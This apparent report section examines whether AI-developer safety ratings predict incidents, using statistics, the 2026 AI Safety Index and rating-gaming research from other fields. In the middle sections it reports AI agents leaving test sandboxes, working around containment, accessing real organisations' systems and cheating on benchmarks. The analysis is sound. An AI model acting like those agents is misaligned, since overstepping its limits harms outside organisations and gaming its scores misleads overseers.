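Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tested the idea without a commercial score. They used 258 measurements that anyone can make from outside an organisation, such as signs of badly configured servers, to predict which organisations would suffer a breach. Their method correctly flagged about 90% of the organisations that were breached and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. Some of the researchers later founded a company to sell such predictions.

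Even at that level of accuracy, most of the firms flagged can be ones that won't have a breach if breaches are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms will have a breach next year. The method flags 90 of them, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 firms that won't, so about 92% of the flagged firms have no breach. The flag would still help an insurer decide which firms to inspect or charge more, but it would be a poor reason to call any one firm unsafe.

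In *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, academic researchers Choi and Johnson (2021) found that US hospitals with low ratings from Bitsight, a commercial rating company, had a higher risk of a breach. Hospitals are well suited to such a test because the law requires them to report large breaches of patient data.

The rating companies also promote studies, some carried out with the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, in which low-rated firms had more breaches. Research that a vendor funds or helps to produce deserves less weight, because the vendor has an incentive to publicise only favourable results. These findings are, however, in the same direction as those of the academic work.

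### Nine companies are very few

Ratings of AI developers cover far fewer parties than these ratings do. The smaller the group, the stronger a correlation has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. At the usual 5% level, Spearman's correlation must reach:

| Parties rated | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

If the rater predicted in advance that better grades would go with fewer incidents, a correlation of 0.60 is enough to pass the test with nine companies. Few ratings of any kind predict outcomes that well. If the true correlation were a respectable 0.5, a test on nine companies would reach 0.70, the threshold without an advance prediction, only about one time in five. A failed test would therefore be weak evidence against the rating.

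### The AI Safety Index and the incidents of 2026

The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index allows a rough test because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for it on 3 June. In the following months, four companies disclosed or confirmed that their AI agents had entered outside systems without authorisation during tests. OpenAI did so on 21 July and Meta in early August (Xinhua, *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"*, 2026). Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July (Sinkewicz, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed its own incidents on 18 September (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

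| Company | Index rank | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | Yes |
| Meta | 4 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 5 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | No |
| xAI | 7 | No |
| DeepSeek | 8 | No |
| Mistral | 9 | No |

The four companies on the list have the four best grades. There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine, so the chance of this pattern under random ordering is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. As a forecast of which companies would be on the list, the Index has an AUC of 0, because in all 20 pairs of a listed and an unlisted company, the one with the listed incidents had the better grade.

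The list of incidents has since grown. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on outside systems, including government websites, though it said the effects were minimal (Business Standard, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Its filing for a stock-market listing describes four models that reached live outside systems during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. News reports up to early December did not link a fifth company from the Index to such incidents.

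Two of the lower-graded companies, Alibaba and xAI, reportedly had near misses. Cohere, a Canadian competitor, said a safeguard had stopped an Alibaba model it was testing from uploading a file to an outside server, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*. In Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, the security firm NewCore says its own product blocked all 31 unapproved attempts by two xAI agents to reach company data. A similar report concerns Moonshot, a Chinese developer that the Index doesn't grade. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) says a US security firm found that a Moonshot model had left a British government test environment.

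### How much the result depends on the definition

Nobody fixed the outcome of this test before the incidents became public. The pattern attracted attention because it was striking, and the opposite pattern would have been just as striking, so 2 in 126 is a fairer figure even before any other correction. Other reasonable definitions give weaker results:

| What counts | Index ranks of the companies | Chance of ranks at least this high |
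|---|---|---|
| Entry that became public after the cut-off | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 in 126 (0.8%) |
| The same, without Google | 1, 2, 4 | 2 in 84 (2.4%) |
| Entry or a blocked attempt | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4 in 84 (4.8%) |
| Only agents that worked around their containment | 2 | 2 in 9 (22%) |

There is a good case for leaving Google out, because its incidents took place in May, before the evidence cut-off, and a forecast can't be tested on events that had already happened. The same problem affects some events at other companies. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted a US visa application in May and another 19 in August. A proper test would need the date of every event and would exclude any company whose events all came before June.

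The last row follows a distinction in Tom's Guide. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them, while Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to test environments left connected to the internet. An insurer might care about both kinds of failure, but they have different causes. With only one company on the list, the test has almost no statistical power.

The incidents also weren't independent. The testing firm Irregular ran Google's tests and was also involved in incidents at the other three companies, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. If one firm's mistakes caused several of the incidents, the list contains fewer than four separate pieces of evidence.

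### Why good grades need not cause incidents

The better-graded companies differ from the others in several ways that could put them on this list, so even a result that luck can't explain wouldn't mean that good safety practices make agents more dangerous.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may be more capable than others. An agent needs hacking skills to break into anything, so a weaker one given the same opportunity may fail. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Xinhua. Because an outside body ran these tests, the companies' willingness to disclose can't explain the difference.

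Capability may not be the whole explanation, though. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that, after a separate incident in another of the institute's tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from an attack once it had started, even when the company told it that it was dealing with real people. That is a safety weakness as well as a sign of the model's ability, and a buyer would want to know about it whatever grade the company has.

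The top companies may also test more, and this alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that all nine companies are equally careful and their agents enter an outside system once per 10,000 hours of testing. Four companies run 20,000 hours each and the other five run 1,000 hours each. A heavy tester then has an 86% chance of at least one incident, and a light tester has a 10% chance. The chance that all four heavy testers have an incident and none of the light testers does is

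0.865⁴ × 0.905⁵ ≈ 0.34

With these hours, the pattern that has a 1 in 126 chance under random ordering would turn up about one time in three. The hours are invented because the companies' real ones aren't public. But a company can raise its Index grade by doing more testing, which is the work during which these incidents happened. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment to its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. All four companies on the list have a D+ or better in that domain, and none of the other five does.

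Similarly, a company that reports serious incidents can gain both a better grade and a longer list of incidents, because one of the Index's indicators covers such reporting. The four companies were not equally open. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* says that Irregular told Google about its incidents at the end of July, but Google disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal got in touch in September. Google said disclosure had not been necessary because the model caused no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. Meta confirmed its incident after a press report, so without journalists the list might have included only two of the four companies.

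Some experts suspect a commercial motive for the disclosures. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking ability conveniently served as an advertisement. If he is right, companies with the most impressive models have an extra reason to publish such warnings.

Several companies near the bottom of the Index release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios quotes Mistral's objection that customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and that the Index penalises this approach. Releasing open weights also makes incidents harder to count. If a customer's copy of a Mistral model entered another firm's systems, Mistral might never find out. The Alibaba attempt became known because Cohere happened to be testing the model and chose to publish.

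So regulators can't use the 2026 incidents to determine whether the practices that the Index rewards reduce harm. Buyers can still draw a narrower conclusion, that anyone who used the grades to predict which companies would soon report intrusions by their agents would have got the order backwards.

### An expert ranking of risks against an incident record

Expert judgement has also been tested on a much larger set of AI incidents, although the experts were ranking kinds of risk rather than companies. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on language models. Two of its leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), compared the experts' ranking of 20 candidate risks with one based on reported incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*.

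About 29 practitioners had scored the risks. Three language models sorted 6,639 incident reports into the 20 categories, and a statistical model corrected the counts for expected classification errors. Three risks dropped out because the data could not support an estimate. For the remaining 17, the weighted kappa, the measure of agreement used in the MIT pilot, was only 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

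The largest gaps between the expert and incident rankings have plausible explanations. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Lambros and Wilson suggest that few successful attacks reach the public record because developers defend against them so actively. Misinformation ranked second by incidents and thirteenth among the experts, partly because one source database contains many deepfakes. Attacks on an agent's long-term memory ranked fourth among the experts but had almost no incidents, perhaps because the threat is so new.

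The low kappa is weak evidence against the experts. They were judging importance, which includes severity, whereas the incident ranking counts only frequency. The classifiers were also unreliable in some categories. In the worst one, only 13% of the reports they assigned belonged there. And the incidents had already happened, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether the experts can predict new ones.

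Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust, mainly because the results held up when they tried other classifiers. That check supports their method of sorting incidents, but it doesn't show that the experts were right, because the two rankings could disagree even if a classifier sorted every report perfectly. The version of the list that OWASP published in August 2026 gives the experts' votes three times the weight of the incident data. This is defensible while the data are so patchy, but it limits how much future incidents will influence the list.

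### What a fair test would need

For AI developers, the most important missing figure is exposure. A rater would need the number of hours each company's agents ran with access to tools or networks, counted separately for tests and ordinary use. Cohere's report on the Alibaba model is a rare example that includes such a denominator. According to The Vanguard USA, it reports the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its evaluation runs.

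All the companies would also have to report under the same rule. In October 2026 the White House declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, but Aydogan notes that its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. The reports would also have to be public, or at least available to the rater. Even a large number of voluntary reports would not be enough. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's long-running voluntary system for aviation safety reports carries a warning that its data can't show how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common.

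Running identical tests on every company's models would remove the differences in disclosure and in the amount of testing. The security start-up Gray Swan now does this with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, with rates as low as 0.8%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Except for Google, these results fit the Index's ratings better than the list of intrusions does. Other Google models came first on resistance to prompt injection, so a rater who chose the benchmark after seeing the results could make Google look like either the best or one of the worst.

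The test should include capability as a baseline. If ranking the companies by their models' hacking ability predicts incidents at least as well as the Index does, the grades add nothing beyond capability for predicting incidents. A rater could also compare only companies whose models are about equally capable, but that may leave just two or three of the nine.

The shortage of companies is the hardest part to fix. The roughly 70 incidents needed to detect a doubled rate must also have separate causes. Pooling ten editions of the Index over five years would give about 90 results instead of nine, but they would provide less evidence than 90 independent results because the same companies appear each time. An insurer that grades hundreds of deployments could run a useful test much sooner, since it can require every policyholder to report its incidents and its use.

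## How rated parties respond to a scoring rule

When an insurer requires policyholders to report their incidents and usage, and bases premiums on those reports, it gives them a reason to change what they report. A firm loses nothing by logging a wrong refund before the rating exists, but every entry costs it money once the log affects next year's premium. A rating that predicted well on old records may therefore predict badly on records from firms that know the scoring rule.

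### Seven ways to raise a score

A firm that runs a refund agent and wants a better rating can respond in several ways:

| Response | Example | Effect on the record | Effect on actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Adding a check before large refunds | Fewer incidents | Falls |
| Reporting less or later | Holding back an incident until after renewal | Fewer incidents on file | None |
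| Shifting blame to a partner | Attributing a wrong refund to the model's developer | The incident moves to another party's record | None |
| Testing selectively | Running ten tests and publishing the best | Higher test score | None |
| Serving only easy uses | Refusing disputed refunds | Lower incident rate | Falls for the agent, may rise elsewhere |
| Improving only scored items | Training on a benchmark's own questions | Higher test score | Little or none |
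| Starting again | Registering the same agent under a new name | The old incidents disappear | None |

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes improvement from gaming by the kind of feature a rated party changes. Improvement means changing a feature that causes the true outcome, while gaming means changing a proxy, which affects only the score. For a refund agent, a working limit on payments is a causal feature, and the length of the firm's safety policy is a proxy.

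Serving only easy uses is hard to classify. The agent in the earlier example fails on 0.1% of simple requests and 2% of disputed ones. If the firm stops giving it disputed requests, its overall failure rate falls from about 0.2% to 0.1%, although the agent is no better. Customers benefit if trained staff take over those requests and make fewer mistakes. If nobody takes them over, some customers lose refunds they are owed, and those losses won't appear in the agent's record.

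A developer can also end up improving only the scored items without meaning to deceive anyone. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI developers that divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Scores diverged from users' satisfaction when both the benchmarks emphasised different abilities from those users needed and developers learned that working towards the benchmarks raised scores faster. The benchmarks gave more weight than users did to reasoning and coding and, late in the simulation, less to safety. Dave and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses to test, because their assumptions partly determine the gap between scores and satisfaction.

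### How higher stakes weaken a score

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analysed what happens when some parties are better at gaming than others. In a simplified version of their model,

score = quality + k × gaming ability

Suppose each extra point on the score is worth k to a developer, where k grows with the stakes. Gaming ability measures how easily the developer can raise its score without improving. Gaming the score by b points takes effort worth b² ÷ (2 × gaming ability), so each further point takes more effort than the last, and the next one takes effort worth b ÷ gaming ability. The developer stops when that effort reaches k, so b = k × gaming ability.

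Now assume that quality and gaming ability are independent and both have a variance of 1. The variance of the score is 1 + k², and quality contributes 1 of it. The squared correlation of score with quality, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, is therefore

1 ÷ (1 + k²)

| k | Squared correlation | Chance that the better of two developers scores higher |
|---|---|---|
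| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 60% |

The last column assumes that both traits follow a normal distribution. A coin toss would give 50%.

Suppose researchers test a rating while few people use it and k is 0.5. They find a squared correlation of 0.80 and recommend the rating to regulators and insurers, whose use of it raises the stakes. k then rises to 2, and the squared correlation falls to 0.20. The researchers' result was correct when they measured it, but it no longer applies.

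Gaming makes the ranking less accurate because some developers are better at it than others. If all of them were equally good at it, every score would rise by the same amount and the order would stay correct. Even then, an insurer that took the scores at face value would set its premiums too low.

The result also depends on quality and gaming ability being independent. Frankel and Kartik suggest that online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If AI developers are similar and the correlation between the two traits is −0.5, the squared correlation between score and quality at k = 1 is 0.25 instead of 0.50. At k = 2 it is zero, and at higher stakes the worse developers tend to get the better scores.

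### When the rater adjusts

An insurer that notices the gaming will probably give the score less weight. Suppose it estimates a firm's quality as average quality plus β times the gap between the firm's score and the average score. A higher β makes each point worth more to the firm, so in the simplest case k equals β.

Before anyone games the score, the best weight is 1. When the insurer announces it, firms start gaming, and the new data support a weight of only 0.5. The insurer switches to 0.5, firms game less, and the data support 0.8. The weight then moves to 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually settles at about 0.68, where the data support the weight the insurer is already using.

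Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the insurer would do better with a lower weight than this:

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (lowest error) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where the updates settle) | 0.32 |
| 1 (gaming ignored) | 1.00 |

An insurer that sets the weight slightly below 0.68 uses the data a little less well, but it also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. At a weight of 0.59, the insurer will see that the data support 0.74, and it has to keep the lower weight anyway. Competition makes this difficult, because an insurer that uses the scores fully can price more accurately than one that gives them less weight. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat 0.68 as the likely result in a competitive market.

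### When there is a pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies pass-or-fail decisions. Its opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can meet it by buying books that no one reads.

In one model, the rater publishes a rule and each party then decides whether to change what the rater sees. A party does so only if the change is enough to pass and costs less than a pass is worth. Suppose an insurer wants to cover agents whose true test score is above 70, and sets the pass mark at 70. If a pass is worth as much to a firm as it costs to inflate its agent's score by 10 points, every firm whose agent has a true score above 60 will pass. The insurer can correct for this by raising the mark to 80. Then only firms whose agents have true scores above 70 will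 pass, but those with agents between 70 and 80 will have to pay for gaming to get a pass they already deserve.

The correction works because every firm faces the same costs to raise its score. If one firm can gain 20 points by spending what a pass is worth to it, it will pass with a true score of 61, while a firm with a true score of 75 that refuses to game the rule will fail. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of reaching a result depends on the starting point only in a simple way. They proved that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

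A pass mark concentrates gaming among the parties just below it, because those far below would find it too hard to reach and those above already pass. If the pass mark is 70, many scores at 70 and few at 69 should make a rater suspicious. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret isn't a dependable solution, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from who passes.

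### When the rating changes the outcome

Both models so far treat quality as fixed, but a rating can change how many incidents happen. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Its example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work on economic forecasting in 1928.

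Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, and their example can be adapted to insurance. Suppose agents are either risky, with a 70% chance of an incident in a year, or safe, with a 30% chance. An insurer's forecast shifts these chances by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. If the insurer forecasts 70% for a risky agent, the premium rises and the firm has less money for human checks, so the actual chance becomes 74%. The insurer then updates its forecast to 74%, and the chance rises to 74.8%. The forecast eventually settles at 75%, where it is correct for the agents that have received it.

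Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. It would pass a calibration test, but a different forecast would have a smaller squared error. If the insurer forecasts 83% for risky agents and 17% for safe ones, the actual chances become about 77% and 23%. Each forecast is off by about 7 points, but the outcomes are easier to predict because their chances are now closer to 0% or 100%. An insurer that cared only about minimizing its squared error would overstate the danger of risky agents and cause more of them to have incidents.

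A bad rating can also prompt a firm to fix the fault. The firm then has fewer incidents than the rater predicted, which makes the rating look less accurate in a test of predictive validity. Whoever runs the test should therefore record which firms knew their rating and what they changed.

Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of their framework. They prove that repeated updating settles at a stable point if the measure of error is well behaved and outcomes don't react too strongly to the forecast. Without these conditions, it may never settle. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes conditions under which updating also settles when several parties, such as competing insurers, update at once.

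### When higher stakes help

The case against high stakes is much weaker if the effort to raise a score also improves quality. Suppose half of every gain in the first model is real, so a developer that raises its score by 2 points also raises its quality by 1. At k = 2, the squared correlation between the score and the new quality is then 0.90, compared with 0.20 when all of the gain is gaming. The correlation never falls below 0.89, and it rises again at very high stakes because the developers then differ mainly in how much they have improved.

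In this version, average quality also rises with the stakes, and that may matter more to the public than the score's accuracy. If all of the gain is real, the score matches quality perfectly however high the stakes are.

Frankel and Kartik consider two similar exceptions. First, a user may value the ability to raise a score in itself, as a college might value a student's ability to prepare for an exam. In the simplest settings of their model, if this ability makes up more than about 38% of what the user wants to know, the rater should give the score more weight than its updates settle on. Second, the rater may want to encourage the effort itself, which can also justify giving the score more weight than that.

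A rater has to find out what a developer would do to raise its score. If the test uses fresh, realistic refund requests, the easiest way may be to build an agent that makes fewer wrong payments. With a fixed public list of 200 questions, it is probably easier to train the agent on those questions.

### Whether to report an incident

Suppose a firm is the only party that knows about one of its incidents. Reporting it costs the firm 1, in higher premiums and lost customers. If the firm conceals the incident and somebody finds out, the cost is 3. With a chance p of discovery, concealment costs 3p on average, so it pays when

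3p < 1, or p < 1/3

A rating that counts self-reported incidents adds to the cost of reporting. If it also counts concealed incidents that come to light, and gives them the same weight, the firm's decision still shifts towards concealment:

| Extra cost of each incident in the rating | Cost if reported | Cost if concealed and found | Concealment pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
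| 3 | 4 | 6 | 67% |

To keep the limit at one-third, the rating would have to penalise a concealed incident three times as heavily as a reported one.

Even a heavier penalty for concealed incidents may not rank firms correctly. Suppose two firms have 10 incidents each. The first reports them all, while the second conceals them all and outsiders discover 2. On a simple count, the second firm looks five times safer. If each concealed incident that is discovered counts three times, the second firm still looks better, with 6 against 10. At a 20% chance of discovery, each one would have to count five times for the two firms to score the same.

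Research on cyberattacks suggests that companies conceal the worst incidents. Amir, Levi and Livne's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a disclosure and 3.56% in the month after a concealed attack was discovered. Part of the difference could be a punishment for concealment, but damage estimates and a severity index also showed that the concealed attacks were more serious. The researchers estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance of one.

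Companies that concealed attacks tended to have weaker governance and fewer analysts following them. If AI firms behave the same way, self-reported incident counts will be least complete for the firms that outsiders watch least. The counts would also omit the incidents an insurer most needs to know about. The study covers only concealed attacks that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many remain hidden.

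A developer can also avoid deciding whether to report incidents by not looking for them. If it keeps short logs and rarely checks them, it has little to report and nothing to conceal. Even a careful search can miss incidents, so a missing report does not prove concealment. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which studies misbehaviour by AI systems, notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. It also argues for counting the cases that safeguards contained as well as the failures, which would give a rater some evidence of how closely a developer looks for incidents.

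### Why a short record is cheaper to game

On a short record, a single event can change the score considerably. An agent with 3 incidents in 1 million requests can lower its raw rate from 3 per million to 2 by concealing one incident. An agent with 24 incidents in 12 million requests would lower its rate only from 2 per million to 1.92 by concealing one.

Shrinkage reduces this advantage without removing it. Under the credibility formula, concealing one incident lowers the estimate by 1 ÷ (w + K), where w is the exposure in millions of requests. With a K of 2 million, the estimate falls by 0.33 incidents per million requests for the agent with the short record and by 0.07 for the one with the long record. The reduction is almost five times as large for the short record, compared with 12 times without shrinkage.

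Fake successes also raise a score more when the record is short. Under the beta formula, an agent that succeeded in 3 of 5 jobs scores 0.57, and ten fake successes raise this to 0.82. The same ten raise the score of an agent with 60 successes in 100 jobs from 0.60 to 0.63.

Selective testing can raise a score through luck, without any false data. Suppose a developer enters ten identical versions of a model in a private comparison and publishes only the best result. The published score will be too high by an average of about 17 points on Arena's scale if each version gets 1,000 votes, and about 5 points if each gets 10,000.

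### New names and distrust of newcomers

If newcomers start at their group's average rate, any agent with a worse rate can gain by taking a new name. With the earlier group average of 2 incidents per million requests and the same K, an agent with 5 incidents in its first million requests has an estimate of 3 per million, and a new name brings it back to 2. An agent with 12 incidents in 12 million requests has an estimate of 1.1, so it would lose by starting again. A long, good record gives a firm a reason to keep its name, but few AI agents have had time to build one. A large developer can hardly change its name, but it can rename a model, and a small operator can cheaply register an agent again.

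Raters who know that agents can restart with a clean record will expect some newcomers to be old agents with bad records. If half of the newcomers are new agents that average 2 incidents per million requests, and the other half are restarts that average 6, the best estimate for an unknown newcomer is 4, which is twice the average rate of the new agents.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) makes a stronger case for distrusting newcomers, which holds even when almost all of them are honest. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

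When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who have just cheated. But if players can freely take new names, one can cheat, gain 1 more than by cooperating, and return as a newcomer. To prevent this, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, often enough to cancel that gain, and newcomers have to accept it until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues".

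If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer then averages roughly 0 in its first round, instead of the 1 it would get if everyone trusted it. It recovers about half of this loss over an average stay of ten rounds by later cheating other newcomers. The net loss is about half a unit per player, or 5% of what full cooperation would provide. If players stay for only five rounds on average, the net loss is 11%.

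Friedman and Resnick considered whether players could trust newcomers unless somebody had cheated in the previous round. In a large group, somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round, so players would almost never trust newcomers. They prove that when new names are free, no stable arrangement in a large population with occasional mistakes does much better than charging newcomers dues.

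An AI agent with no record to rely on could face higher premiums, lower limits on cover or a period without large customers. Suppose an insurer charges such an agent double for its first three months. The agent pays 5% more over its lifetime if it stays in service for five years, but almost 38% more if its developer replaces it after eight months. Honest entrants with little money may not survive the first three months, which leaves established firms with less competition.

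Giving newcomers a low starting rating to deter restarts under new names also conflicts with accurate prediction. If the deterrent works, most newcomers will be honest, and the rating will understate their quality. If the rater raises it to match their true average, restarting becomes attractive again. The rater could instead give every newcomer an accurate estimate and charge a separate fee for a new name. However, Friedman and Resnick warn that a fee high enough to deter rich participants can keep poorer ones out.

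## Ratings whose subjects adapted: evidence and safeguards

Models of gaming rest on assumptions about how easily rated parties can change their scores. Surgeons, nursing homes and restaurants have been publicly rated for long enough to show how rated parties respond in practice, and researchers can check the results against hospital records of deaths, injuries and illness. Researchers can't yet check AI ratings against independent outcomes of this kind, but some of the same responses have already appeared.

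### Surgeons who could choose their patients

New York State began collecting data on heart bypass operations in 1989 and soon published death rates for hospitals, then for named surgeons. Some surgeons treat sicker patients than others, so the state adjusts the rates:

risk-adjusted rate = actual death rate ÷ expected death rate × state average

The expected rate depends on the illnesses recorded for each patient. If 3% of a surgeon's patients die, the expected rate is 4%, and the state average is 3%, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 2.25%. A surgeon can lower the adjusted rate by operating better, by recording more illnesses, or by turning away patients whose risk of death is higher than the formula predicts.

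Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The actual death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The two differ because patients' records made them look sicker in 1992. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% within a few years. Better record-keeping may explain some of that increase, but it is unlikely that lung disease itself more than doubled.

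The evidence on whether surgeons turned patients away is mixed. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which also published death rates, and 63% said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found no sign that elderly patients in New York had lost access to surgery. Among these patients, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. However, Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) found that deaths fell by a similar amount in Massachusetts, which did not publish death rates.

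*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared changes among elderly patients admitted with a heart attack in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. It included patients who never had an operation, so it could detect harm to them too. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients did worse. A study of bypass patients alone can miss this harm, because a patient who is refused surgery and dies doesn't count as a surgical death.

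Even so, the scores continued to predict outcomes. Jha and Epstein (2006) checked New York's reports against later results and found that patients who picked a top-rated hospital or surgeon were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. A rating can therefore remain accurate for the people who receive a service while harming those who no longer get it. A refund agent that refuses every disputed request would create the same problem.

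### Nursing homes that report on themselves

The US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. Under the original rules, a home started with its stars from state inspections. It could gain one star for good staffing and another for good results on measures such as falls and bedsores. Homes reported the data for both extra stars themselves, so a home with three stars from inspections could reach five using its own data.

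The share of nursing homes with four or five stars rose from 37% in 2009 to nearly half in 2013, according to Thomas (2014) in the New York Times. The increase had to come from the data that homes reported about themselves, because the government fixes the share of homes at each level of inspection stars within a state.

Real improvements in care could also have produced it, so telling the two apart requires outside evidence. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) used hospital bills to identify 150,828 falls that seriously injured nursing-home residents from 2011 to 2015. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. Silver-Greenberg and Gebeloff (2021), also in the New York Times, compared the self-reported measures with inspections and found that homes with five stars for quality of care were nearly as likely to fail an inspection as to do very well in one.

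### Restaurant grades and a result that did not hold

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. For years, the program was a leading example of a public grade that made people safer.

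Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more years of hospital data and with illnesses that doctors must report by law, and the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions there would have fallen anyway. Other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same apparent effect.

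This removes the evidence that the grades reduced illness, though it doesn't prove that they were useless. It also leaves open whether scores rose because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that in New York City, where 13 points or fewer earn an A, scores clustered just inside the limit and one inspection was a poor predictor of the next.

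### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find models being tested privately, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. The paper discloses that much of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

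Singh and colleagues simulated how much private testing helped, but their paper gives two incompatible results: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, which determines the size of the gain. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

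Arena's figure is plausible if the only advantage is luck. Among fifty identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 15 points above the true score. But variants also differ in ways that more votes would not average out. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of one Cohere model that did well on different benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error overlap, so luck may account for part of the gap. Any remaining gap would reflect a real difference in how much Arena's users like the two versions, and it would persist with new votes.

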